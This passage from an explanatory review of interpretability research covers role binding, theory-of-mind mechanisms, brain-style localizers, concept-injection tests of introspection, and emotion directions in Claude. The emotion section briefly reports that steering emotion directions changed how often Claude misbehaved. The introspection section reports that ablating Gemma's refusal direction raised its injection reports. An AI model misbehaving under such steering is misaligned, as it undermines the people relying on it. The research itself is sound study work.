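The roles might still be only word positions. McCoy and colleagues had also fitted the vectors that seven language models compute at the full stop after a sentence, and roles based on word order fitted them substantially better than roles based on syntax. For GPT-OSS, they therefore designed pairs of edits that move an adjective between the same two word positions but different grammatical positions. When the sentences contained prepositional phrases, an edit made for one structure worked on the other at most 7% of the time, which suggests that the roles are grammatical. With relative clauses, the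 rate was as high as 61% in some cases, so word position probably still matters.

### Could the method find symbols anywhere?

A scheme with more roles has more adjustable numbers, which could by itself make it fit better. But when McCoy and colleagues tried a scheme with 729 roles, which labelled each letter by its neighbours, it fitted the letter networks worse than the two-ended scheme with 21. They also trained networks to sort letters alphabetically, a task in which the original order is irrelevant. The scheme that discards order fitted these networks well, so the method can also detect that structure is missing. For GPT-OSS, it is harder to rule out the number of roles as the reason for the better fit, because the best scheme had more roles than its main rival in five of the six tasks.

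Another control shows that a good fit alone proves little about whether a network has reusable roles. McCoy and colleagues built a network that could not have them, because it used a separate random vector for every combination of letter and position. DISCOVER still fitted it well. They therefore refitted the equation without certain combinations, such as C in third place, and tested it on inputs that contained them. The equation still worked for a network built with reusable roles but failed completely for the network without them.

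The language models mostly passed this harder test. The equation predicted new combinations well above chance for the full-stop vectors of all seven models and for all of GPT-OSS's six tasks except arithmetic. Passing sometimes depended on a penalty for using more dimensions than the equation needs. In the three models where the researchers compared results with and without the penalty, it raised accuracy on sentences with several new combinations from zero to between 86% and 90%. They tuned the penalty on separate combinations, and the network without reusable roles failed the same kind of test, so the penalty probably doesn't create the structure.

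The researchers withheld those combinations from the equation but not from the language models' own training. A model may therefore have a systematic code only for combinations that appeared in its training. McCoy and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, because networks often fail at new combinations. In one earlier experiment, networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as a subject often made errors when it was an object. Handling new combinations is a large part of what implementationalists mean by having symbols.

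A good fit also does not favor Smolensky's proposal over the main alternative ways of encoding symbols in vectors, because those alternatives are special cases of the same equation. More than one group has used the general approach. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) used tensor-product probes to study how a network represents the squares of a game board. The vectors they recovered were more alike for squares close together on the same row, column or diagonal.

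McCoy and colleagues think their results favour limitivism. One of their arguments uses a decoder trained to reconstruct complex sentences from GPT-OSS's full-stop vectors. The decoder got 71% right from the model's own middle-layer vectors and 96% from the equation's approximations of them. They infer that the model has a noisy version of a structure that the equation expresses exactly. That is plausible, but the equation also has an advantage because the researchers give it the correct words and positions for every sentence.

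### Several ways to look up an answer

A model can have an abstract code for roles and still look up the answer in a way no programmer would choose. Feng and Steinhardt used very short lists, and other early studies suggested that models find the right clause by its position in the list. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested this with up to 20 clauses.

Their method is easiest to follow with four. The model reads "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea" and a question about what Tim loves. The researchers then patch in the final-token vector from a second prompt, "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea", which asks what Ann loves. There are three informative answers:

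| What the patched vector carries | Answer | Name of the mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| "The second clause" | jam | positional |
| "Ann" | ale | lexical |
| A pointer to "pie" | pie | reflexive |

They found all three mechanisms in nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with between 2 and 72 billion parameters. In Gemma-2 2B, position determined the answer at the beginning and end of a list of 20, but it accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle, where the positional signal was blurred and often led to a neighbouring clause. The reflexive mechanism is needed because attention only reaches backwards. By the time the model reads "tea", it can no longer add anything to its vector for "Tim", so it has to answer a question about who loves tea another way.

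Gur-Arieh and colleagues then wrote a formula for the score that the model gives to the answer in clause $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the clauses that the three mechanisms select. The first term is a bell curve around the positional choice, wider when that choice is in the middle of the list, and each of the other two terms adds weight to a single clause. The formula's predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to Gemma's answer probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. Position alone scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for treating every clause as equally likely.

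The evidence supports one part of the imported theory fairly well. Language models have abstract codes for roles and pairings, which they reuse with different words and sometimes across tasks. The evidence does not support the idea that they follow a single symbolic procedure. A program that stored 20 pairs would not confuse the tenth with the eleventh, or change how it looked them up according to their place in the list, so the models researchers have examined seem to have learned something messier. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, by Smolensky and colleagues, describes a language for writing symbolic programs that a transformer could run, but this concerns what transformers can do in principle.

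### Comparison with the human brain

People might also bind words to roles in a messy way, so the lack of a uniform procedure doesn't by itself make language models unlike us. *Human brains track who did what to whom* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a brain-imaging study in *eLife* that tested the resemblance more directly. James Fodor (not the Fodor of the 1980s dispute), Carsten Murawski and Shinsuke Suzuki wrote 108 sentences, many of which used nearly the same words in different roles, such as "the cameraman brought the equipment to the director" and "the director brought the cameraman to the equipment".

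The final analysis included 30 people, who read the sentences in a scanner. The researchers compared their brain activity with vectors from five transformer models and with two models that explicitly encode sentence structure. Brain activity was closer to the models with explicit roles than to the transformer vectors. This is evidence against the idea that language models organise such sentences as people do. The design is better suited to the question than studies using ordinary stories, where a model can match brain activity just by tracking vocabulary.

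The five transformers included SentBERT, ERNIE 2.0 and OpenAI's embeddings, but none of the models that McCoy or Gur-Arieh and their colleagues examined. A sentence vector can also contain usable information about roles even if its overall similarity to other vectors depends mostly on the words. One of the models with explicit roles used GPT-4 to label those roles, so at least one language model could identify who did what to whom.

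McCoy and colleagues suggest that brains might use tensor products, partly because language models predict brain activity well and tensor products fit language models well. The new result weakens the first reason for sentences that differ mainly in their roles. The models that matched brain activity best had explicit roles, so the result doesn't count against role codes in the brain.

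## Theory of mind and brain-style localizers

To follow a story about people, a reader has to bind each person to the right role and keep track of what each one knows. Psychologists call the ability to attribute beliefs, wishes and other mental states to oneself and others theory of mind. Researchers who look for this ability inside language models took their test stories from psychology, and some also took their method from brain imaging.

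### The false-belief task

Psychologists have used the false-belief task since 1983. In one version, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk without her seeing. The correct answer to "What does Noor believe is in the pitcher?" is oat milk. In the control version, Noor sees the swap, so the correct answer is almond milk. Researchers need both versions because a model can pass the control by always naming the milk now in the pitcher, or pass the false-belief version by always naming the first milk.

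Michal Kosinski gave language models 40 such tasks, newly written so that the models could not have memorised them, and GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. Tomer Ullman then showed that small changes to such tasks could make models fail, as *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. In one standard story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and believes the label. Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 answered correctly on many of the original stories, but its answers to the altered ones did not reflect the change in what the person believed.

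GPT-3.5 is an old model, and *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) reports that reasoning makes models more robust on these tasks. But according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey from October, the leading models match people on many theory-of-mind tests and still make mistakes when the format changes slightly. A model may also correctly predict what someone believes but fail to act on that prediction.

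Psychologists hold that success on a theory-of-mind test should not be explainable by any simpler process. This is a good rule for studies of a model's internals too.

### Neurons, probes and weights

The earliest of these internal studies copied an experiment on people. Mohsen Jamali and colleagues had recorded 212 neurons in the human prefrontal cortex, and 49 of them (23%) fired differently depending on whether a character's belief was true or false. In *Unveiling theory of mind in large language models*, Jamali, Williams and Cai (2023) ran similar stories through Falcon, LLaMA, Pythia and GPT-2 models and tested each activation dimension for the same difference. They found it in 6.3% of dimensions in the best layer of the best model.

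This figure is hard to interpret. The threshold was p < 0.05, which about 5% of dimensions would normally pass by chance. However, the stories came in closely matched pairs, which makes the test stricter than usual, and shuffling the words lowered the percentages in large models. So the dimensions probably responded to something in the stories, but not necessarily to belief. In one pair, Charles leaves his wallet on a shop counter, and it either falls on the floor or stays there. A dimension that responded only to whether the wallet moved would distinguish these two stories.

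Jamali and colleagues also trained a decoder to tell true-belief from false-belief stories. Its accuracy was 81% for the largest Falcon model and averaged 67% for small models, although the small models answered false-belief questions no better than chance. The small models therefore contained information that they did not use to answer. In the human experiment, the neurons encoded the scenario correctly 72% of the time when the person answered correctly and 56% when the person was wrong, according to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site. The language-model study based its trial-by-trial comparison on the decoder's successes instead of the model's answers, and it did not intervene on the units.

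In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) gave Mistral-7B a story about Noor, followed by a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk", and trained probes on every attention head. Many heads carried information about whether the statement was true. Probes on most heads did no better than chance at predicting whether Noor believed it, but some in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy. They then intervened by steering the most informative heads towards the combination "Noor believes this, and it is false".

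| Accuracy before and after steering | True-belief stories | False-belief stories | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 95% → 85% | 33% → 66% | 31% → 58% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 73% → 63% | 47% → 74% | 37% → 38% |

The last column matters most because it counts the scenarios in which a model got both versions right. Mistral improved a lot. It had been strongly biased towards answering with what was really true, and steering may have reduced that bias enough for information it already had to affect the answer. DeepSeek did better on false beliefs but worse on true ones, and random vectors gave it a slightly better joint score (40%). Steering seems to have made DeepSeek attribute false beliefs more often without helping it tell when to do so.

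In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) looked for theory of mind in the weights. They estimated which weights most affected performance on false-belief tasks and their controls, excluded those that also mattered most for predicting ordinary text, and set those that remained to an average value. In Llama-3-8B, this changed at most 0.003% of the weights in each matrix and lowered the average score from 61.7% to 49.0%. Random changes had no such effect.

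But changing these weights also made most of the models worse at repeating a passage of text and at MMLU, a general knowledge exam, so the weights are not specific to theory of mind. Wu and colleagues trace the damage to rotary position encoding, which these models use to represent each token's position in the text. Jamba, which doesn't use this encoding, did slightly better after the change. The researchers tried about 25 sizes of change for each model and reported the one that lowered the theory-of-mind score most.

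Another problem with the average score is that six of the eight story types are controls in which the character knows the truth. In the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3-8B, accuracy rose from 87.5% to 96% on one false-belief task and fell from 68% to 64% on the other. The net decline in the average came entirely from the controls. In the base version, however, false-belief scores fell sharply, so the pattern varies between closely related models.

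### The lookback mechanism

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) give a much more detailed account in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. They wrote a set of very regular stories called CausalToM. In a typical story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. If the question is what Carla believes the cup contains, the answer is "coffee", but if it asks about Bob's belief, the answer is "unknown".

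They propose that the model labels each character, object and drink as the first or second of its kind. These labels are called ordering IDs. Bob, the bottle and beer are all first, and Carla, the cup and coffee are all second. In Llama-3-70B, the model then answers the question about Carla as follows:

1. In layers 20 to 34, the vectors at "Carla" and "cup" hold the labels "second character" and "second object".
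2. Attention copies both labels to the word "coffee", where they are present in layers 33 to 38. They serve as an address. Next to them is the label of the drink itself, "second drink".
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model copies the same two labels to the last token of the prompt, by layer 34. This copy is the pointer. Attention compares the pointer with the addresses at the two drinks, finds the match at "coffee", and brings back the label "second drink". Prakash and colleagues call this the binding lookback.
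4. The last token holds "second drink" until about layer 52. This label then serves as a new pointer. It matches the same label at "coffee", and between layers 52 and 56 attention brings back the word itself. This is the answer lookback.

The comparison uses ordinary attention. A head turns the pointer into a query vector and each address into a key vector, and attends most where their dot product is largest. The model fetches a label first and the word afterwards. This makes sense because a transformer processes the story before the question, so it can store information with an address and retrieve it once the question arrives.

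The evidence comes from activation patching. To test the answer lookback, the researchers used a second story in which Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea. They asked the same question about both stories and copied the last token's vector from the second story into the original. After layer 56, the answer changed from "coffee" to "tea", as expected if the vector already contains the word. Between layers 34 and 52, it changed to "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The vector from the second story carried the label "first drink", which refers to beer in the original story. This result would be hard to explain if the vector at these layers carried the name of a drink.

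To test the addresses, the researchers swapped the order of the original story's two sentences. They then replaced the vector at "beer" in the original story with the vector at "beer" from the reordered one, and did the same for "coffee". This changed the words' addresses but not the words themselves. In layers 33 to 38, it switched the model's answer from "coffee" to "beer".

A third experiment changed the labels at the characters and objects. If the pointer and the address both come from these labels, changing the labels should change both, and the two should still match. The answer switched only when the researchers also held the vectors at the drinks fixed, which kept the address at its old value.

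Prakash and colleagues found the mechanism in Llama-3-70B, Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B. They also report it for BigToM, the collection that includes the story about Noor. Each patching experiment used 80 examples that the model had answered correctly, so the results explain success on simple stories but not the failures on altered ones.

### Keeping track of who saw what

None of the four steps refers to a mind, so they would work equally well for a question about which drink is on the second shelf of the second fridge. The model looks up an entry using two keys, much as it does with binding IDs, and Prakash and colleagues expect lookbacks to be useful for many kinds of reasoning about a text. In the basic stories, nobody even has a false belief, since Carla knows what is in her cup and Bob has no information about it.

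The account comes closer to theory of mind when the story includes a sentence such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions", so that Bob should now know about the coffee. Prakash and colleagues propose a third lookback, in which the model creates a visibility ID, a label for the relation between the two people. One copy of the ID stays at the sentence about observing, and another goes to the later tokens, where the model uses it to fetch information about Carla.

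To test this, they patched in activations from a story where one character can observe the other. Patching only the sentence about observing changed the answer from "unknown" to the name of the drink in layers 10 to 23. Patching only the question and answer tokens had the same effect after layer 31. Between these ranges, neither patch worked alone, but patching both did, as expected if the address and the pointer have to match. The lookback may fetch Carla's ordering ID, but stories with two characters are not enough to determine this.

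This mechanism tracks who saw what, or more generally who has access to which information. The same description could apply to a computer system's file permissions. A useful test would replace Bob and Carla with two computers, one of which can read the other's files. If the same lookbacks produced the answer, "access tracking" would be a better name than "theory of mind".

The stories also explicitly state who can observe whom and that the containers are opaque. In Ullman's story, the model has to infer from the word "transparent" that the person can see the popcorn. A model with an excellent visibility lookback could still fail there if it didn't make this inference, because it wouldn't create the right visibility ID.

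As its title indicates, *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) locates the difference between belief and reality in how models route information, with both sharing a slot for the value. *Mechanist* (2026) reports "belief heads" in Pythia models and reproduces them in OLMo, a separate model family.

### Localizers from brain imaging

The lookback study started with a task and traced how the model solved it, whereas functional localizers start with a supposed faculty and look for the units that serve it. In neuroscience, a localizer is a short experiment that identifies a brain network by what it responds to rather than by its anatomical position. For example, people in a scanner read sentences and then lists of made-up words, and the regions that respond more to the sentences count as the language network.

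AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied this procedure to language models. They showed each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, all 12 words long, and recorded the output of every layer. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 32 layers with 4,096 output dimensions each, or 131,072 units. For each unit, they calculated a t-value, which is large when the unit's average response is much higher for sentences than for made-up words and its responses vary little within each set. They treated the 1% of units with the highest t-values as the model's language network and ablated them.

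All the models normally continued "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog". Without its language units, Mistral-7B mostly repeated the word "fool", while ablating an equal number of random units usually left the continuation intact. Across ten models and three language benchmarks, ablating language units clearly lowered scores, even when only 0.125% of units were removed. The language units also responded less to equations and computer code than to sentences, as the human language network does.

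AlKhamissi and colleagues point out a difference between language models and the brain. People with damage confined to their language areas can often still do arithmetic and reason about other people. A language model receives every problem as text, so ablating its language units disrupts everything. The experiment therefore shows that the units are necessary for language, but it can't show whether they serve only language.

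The theory-of-mind localizer used ten false-belief stories and ten stories about an outdated photograph, map or sign. Both kinds of story contain a representation that no longer matches the world, but that representation is a person's belief only in the first kind. The reasoning localizer compared hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic, a contrast that engages the brain's "multiple demand" network.

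Ablating the theory-of-mind units hurt performance more than ablating random units in four of ten models, and the equivalent test gave the same result for the reasoning units in three. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that these systems may emerge less often or be harder to find. The localizer may also be too weak. Ten stories of each kind are enough to find the network in a human brain, but in a model with more than 100,000 units, some will separate two such small sets by chance.

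### Are the selected units specific?

Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) ran a larger follow-up, *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*. It is not a fully independent replication, because AlKhamissi and Martin Schrimpf took part. The study covered 11 language models and 5 vision-language models, with 3 to 90 billion parameters. It used three theory-of-mind benchmarks instead of one, and compared the selected units with the least active units as well as with random ones.

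Ablating the theory-of-mind units did not reduce performance significantly more than either control did. On all three benchmarks, ablating the units selected by the arithmetic localizer lowered theory-of-mind scores more than ablating the theory-of-mind units did. The follow-up also scored model-generated answers, whereas the earlier study compared the probabilities of given answers, which may explain some of the difference between their results. Even so, the follow-up's results are strong evidence against using this localizer to identify theory-of-mind units.

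A better set of stories might help. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) notes that theory of mind may not be a single capability, and that neuroscientists have also used economic games and stories about moral intent to locate the brain network. It reports evidence that language models integrate theory of mind with pragmatic reasoning, which means working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. If so, units important for one would often be important for the other.

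*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) applied localizers to a model whose units have positions on a simulated sheet of brain tissue. It measured selectivity as the difference between responses to the two kinds of stimulus, in standard deviations. The difference was 1.39 for language, 0.54 for mathematical reasoning and 0.15 for theory of mind. All three were statistically significant, but with about 600 units in each network, even a very small difference can be significant.

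The best evidence for specialised social units comes from a different way of selecting them. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks. They wrote each problem in two versions with different correct answers and used attribution patching, a fast approximation to activation patching, to score every MLP neuron:

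$$\text{score} = (a_{\text{alternative}} - a_{\text{original}}) \times \frac{\partial\,(\text{preference for the original answer})}{\partial a}$$

Here $a$ is the neuron's activation. If $a$ is 2 higher in the alternative version, and each increase of 1 lowers the preference for the original answer by 0.3, the score is −0.6. Unlike a localizer, which selects units because they are active, this method selects neurons because they appear to affect the answer.

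For each task, Han and colleagues ablated the 0.1% of neurons with the largest estimated effects on it and tested the model on the other tasks.

| Neurons ablated | Average fall on other tasks in the same domain | Average fall on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | less than 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

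Tasks in one domain might share neurons only because they share vocabulary. Han and colleagues therefore tested GPT-2, which represents the meanings of social and physical words but can't solve the reasoning tasks. Its neurons separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. This control is not decisive, because GPT-2 also represents meaning less well than a modern model. A direct control for similarity of meaning helps, because the overlap between tasks still carried information beyond that similarity.

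The researchers chose tasks from four domains, each matching a known brain network. An algorithm that grouped the tasks by shared neurons, without being given the domains, largely recovered the same four groups. This supports the divisions they tested, though different tasks might reveal other divisions that cut across them.

The social tasks cover more than belief. In one, the model has to infer whether someone will feel anger at a person who took credit or gratitude for help with a flat tyre. Neurons shared across such varied tasks are better evidence of a general social faculty than success on false-belief stories, although ablating them had the smallest effect of the four. It is unclear whether these neurons contribute to lookbacks, because Han and colleagues scored MLP neurons while Prakash and colleagues patched vectors in the residual stream. Ablating the social neurons during the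 CausalToM stories, and during matching stories about computers and files, would help answer this. If only the answers about people got worse, the model would be using something specifically social to track who saw what.

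## Introspection and emotion concepts in language models

Theory of mind covers a person's own mental states as well as other people's. Psychologists call access to one's own states introspection, and disagree about how much of it people have. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) notes that some scholars link it closely to consciousness while others consider it an elaborate illusion. In an influential 1977 paper, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often make up explanations of their own behaviour. Researchers who test language models for introspection are therefore using a disputed concept that can mislead them in many known ways.

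### What a self-report has to depend on

A language model can describe an inner life fluently because its training text is full of people describing theirs. In 2025 Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, devised a test meant to get past this fluency. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions for a report to count as introspective:

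- It is accurate.
- It is grounded, so it would change if the internal state changed. A model that calls itself a transformer is accurate, but it may only be repeating something from its training.
- The state affects the report internally. A model that reads its own strange replies and concludes that something is wrong with it doesn't qualify.
- The model registers a fact about its state before putting it into words.

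The last condition is the hardest to test. Suppose researchers stimulate units that make a model more likely to say "love", then ask it what it is thinking about. The model may begin with "I am thinking about", as almost any answer would, and then say "love" because of the stimulation. It can answer this way without representing the thought as a thought. Lindsey offers only indirect evidence that models meet this condition.

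Some other tests fail a more basic requirement, that the model shouldn't be able to work out the answer from the text alone. Ji-An and colleagues computed labels from a model's activations, showed the model some labelled examples, and had it predict the labels of new inputs. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) re-examined two versions of this task in *Can LLMs Introspect?* In one, a classifier with access only to the input predicted the labels at least as well as the model did. In the other, they redefined the labels so that they no longer matched anything meaningful in the text, and the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always giving the more common label.

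### Injecting a concept

Lindsey's test avoids this problem by adding something to the activations that the text doesn't reveal. To make a vector for "bread", Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread", recorded the residual stream at the last token before the reply, and subtracted the average for other words:

$$v_{\text{bread}} = a_{\text{bread}} - \bar{a}_{\text{other words}}$$

During the test, Lindsey added this vector to the residual stream at the layer it came from, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$:

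$$h'_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha\, v_{\text{bread}}$$

In the prompt, a researcher tells the model that they can inject "thoughts" into it and do so on half of the trials. The researcher then asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about. The injection starts just before this question and continues throughout the answer. An answer counts as a success if it is coherent, says yes, and only then names the right concept. Another Claude model grades the answers.

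In tests with 50 randomly chosen words, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injected concept about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. Success peaked about two thirds of the way through the network, at strengths of 2 and 4. With weaker injections, the model usually denied detecting anything. With stronger ones, the concept dominated its response, so that injecting "vegetables" produced "fruits and vegetables are good for me". Injecting "ocean" once led the model to deny any injected thought and add that the ocean remained calm, so the vector had clearly affected the answer even though the model didn't report it.

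The 20% figure comes from a search over layers and injection strengths, so it is close to the best these models could do on this test. The result also depends on the prompt. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without explaining the experiment, the rate of yes answers was 20% without injection and 42% with it, but only 2 of 50 answers suggested awareness of the injected concept.

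In another experiment, which doesn't mention injected thoughts, Lindsey forced Claude to answer a question with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Claude normally called the word an accident. When Lindsey injected the "bread" vector into the text before the forced word, Claude more often claimed the word as intentional, but injecting it afterwards had no similar effect. So Claude's answer depended partly on what the network had computed before the word appeared. The effect was strongest when Lindsey injected the vector only slightly past the middle of the network, which suggests a different mechanism from the one for detecting injected thoughts. Lindsey's results fit several narrow abilities better than one general faculty of introspection.

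### Replications in open models

Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's weights, so other researchers can't inject vectors into it. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the test with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models. The ranges below show how much the results varied by layer.

| | Said yes after injection | Named the right concept | Said yes without injection |
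|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 3.6–53.9% | 1.3–13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3–31.7% | 0.7–12.9% | 0 of 50 |

These percentages exclude incoherent answers, which became more common as the injections got stronger.

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found the effect in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and two larger ones. They injected the vector only while the model processed the first turn of the conversation, so only the stored results of that processing remained when it answered. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, replicated the effect in Gemma 3 27B, though Lindsey was a co-author.

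The ability to detect an injection seems to come from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Without this training, Gemma's outputs reported an injection in 42.3% of trials that had none, about as often as in trials that had one. Macar and colleagues also tested published snapshots of OLMo from successive stages of training. OLMo began to distinguish the two kinds of trial only after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Training on the preferred answers alone didn't have this effect.

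### A tendency to say yes

An injected vector might simply make a model more likely to answer yes to any question. Lindsey checked this by injecting the same vectors while asking Claude unrelated questions that it normally answers with no, and found no increase in yes answers.

Lederman and Mahowald used questions closer to the original prompt and got less clear results. At many layers, the models were as likely to say that another model had received an injected thought as that they had. For later experiments, they chose layers where this happened less. At one of these layers, Qwen still said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said yes more often when asked about its own injected thoughts, so a bias towards yes explains some of the effect at these layers but probably not all of it.

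Lederman and Mahowald estimated the probabilities of "yes" and "no" at each layer in injection trials where the model finally answered "no". In the middle layers, the ratio of "yes" to "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection. For ordinary questions whose answer is no, injection lowered the ratio.

Macar and colleagues tested whether Gemma's detection of injected concepts depends on a single "yes" direction in activation space. They took pairs of concepts and injected the difference between their vectors, both as A minus B and as B minus A. These two vectors are opposites, so if there were only one "yes" direction, at most one of them could push the model towards "yes". Among pairs of concepts that Gemma usually detected, both vectors led to detection in 23.3% of pairs.

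### Steering towards the injected word

Adding a "bread" vector makes a model more likely to talk about bread, whether or not it can introspect. Lindsey therefore accepts that naming the concept is unsurprising, and is more interested in the fact that the model first says yes when asked whether it detects an injected concept. But a model might say yes only because this gives it an opening to talk about bread. Lindsey tested this with a prompt that invited Claude to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing. Claude still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials.

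If models had some access to the content of an injected thought, their wrong guesses should tend to be close to it in meaning, such as "flour" for "bread". Lederman and Mahowald found that 74.8% of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. Even excluding "apple", Qwen's wrong guesses tended to be more concrete and pleasant than the injected concepts. Both models seem to default to typical nouns when they can't identify the concept.

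When the researchers stopped the injection before Qwen began its answer, it detected injections about as often, but the right concept appeared in its answers much less often when the injection was in the later layers. With continuous injection at layer 35, the right word appeared about 43 words into the answer on average, whereas wrong guesses appeared after about 12. This suggests that one signal leads Qwen to answer yes, and that the concept's name appears later because the vector is still making that word more likely.

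Macar and colleagues also found that Gemma detects and names injected concepts through largely separate mechanisms. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, however, found that enough information about the concept persists after the injection stops to pick it out from a list. Lederman and Mahowald reply that steering could have this lasting effect without the model recognising the concept. The evidence that models can identify an injected concept is much weaker than the evidence that they can detect that one is present.

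### Something abnormal

A model may report an injected thought whenever its processing is unusual, whatever the reason. Lindsey suggests a mechanism of this kind, and Macar and colleagues traced one in Gemma. Soon after the injection layer, features they call "evidence carriers" respond to disturbances in many directions. These features suppress later "gate" features, which otherwise promote the answer "no". Gemma normally doesn't report everything this mechanism detects. When the researchers removed the direction that Gemma uses to refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. They suspect that training models to deny having thoughts also makes them deny injected ones.

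Singh and colleagues added a third kind of trial, in which they injected nothing but the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and related everything to it. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B had mostly passed the original test, but they often classified these trials as injections. When the researchers offered a separate answer for manipulation through the text, Llama scored near chance and chose "injection" disproportionately often, while Qwen mostly chose "no intervention". Gemma also passed the original test and failed the revised one.

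This is good evidence that these models don't specifically detect injections. It is weaker evidence against introspection, because a prompt about an obsession also changes the activations. On such a trial, a model may correctly report an unusual state but misidentify its cause. Singh and colleagues accept that a system could monitor its own states without identifying their source. They also argue that passing their test would not prove introspection. A simple program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever a vector exceeded a certain length might detect injections reliably without representing anything about itself.

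The measured effect is fairly well established, and there is a plausible mechanism for it in Gemma. Whether to call it introspection depends mainly on Lindsey's fourth condition, for which nobody yet has direct evidence. Lederman and Mahowald use the word anyway, because in Nisbett and Wilson's account people also combine a real internal signal with an invented explanation. Singh and colleagues reserve it for a system that represents its own representations. Much of this disagreement is about the definition. But for models to tell us about their goals one day, they would need to report the content of states that arise naturally. Injection tests use artificial states, and the models are worst at reporting content.

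### Emotion concepts in Claude

AI assistants often write that they are happy to help or sorry about a mistake. In Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Sofroniew and colleagues looked for internal representations behind such behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They started with emotion concepts from human psychology that people already have names for. They extracted directions for these concepts from stories about characters, and found that the same representations were active in many other contexts.

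According to *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), which reviews the findings, related emotions had similar representations. They differed mainly along axes close to valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how agitated or calm it is), two dimensions psychologists have long used to describe human emotions. The researchers chose the emotions, but the arrangement came from the activations, so this part of the study is closer to data-first work.

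The match with psychology may not be surprising, because a network that had learned only how people use words like "furious" and "content" might well arrange them in the same way. Psychologists have published people's ratings of valence and arousal for nearly 14,000 English words. Researchers had also already found directions for positive and negative sentiment in language models.

Claude also has separate representations for the current speaker's emotions and the other speaker's. The directions for the current speaker overlap with those from the stories, so the network seems to represent the emotions of the assistant it is playing in much the same way as those of a fictional character. This is consistent with Anthropic's explanation that training pushes models to act like a character with human-like traits, and that they draw on what they have learned about people to do it. The overlap gives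 little reason to think that the representations are private feelings of the network.

Steering with these directions changed Claude's preferences and how often it misbehaved. This is the most important result, since it matters for safety whatever the directions are called and shows that they do more than help Claude talk about emotions. But stories about frightened people also describe what frightened people do, so a "fear" direction might carry information about typical actions as well as fear. Researchers could check this by extracting directions from stories in which people do the same things for different emotional reasons. If steering with those directions still produced different behaviour, the emotional label would be better supported.

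The study does not claim that Claude feels anything. Anthropic describes machinery that "emulates aspects of human psychology", and *Functional Emotion Without Character* treats the results as evidence of emotion concepts, not of complete artificial emotions. The Luo Lab at Stanford suggests that researchers could use such methods for a kind of psychiatric monitoring of language models, but considers it debatable whether a model's emotional computations can teach us about those in brains.

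## The global workspace claim about language models

Injection experiments test whether a model can report something that researchers have put into it. A related question is which of its own activations a model can report, and what else it uses them for. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that the activations Claude can put into words also serve as a shared working memory for its reasoning. They took this idea from global workspace theory, a theory of human consciousness.

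### The theory and its standing in neuroscience

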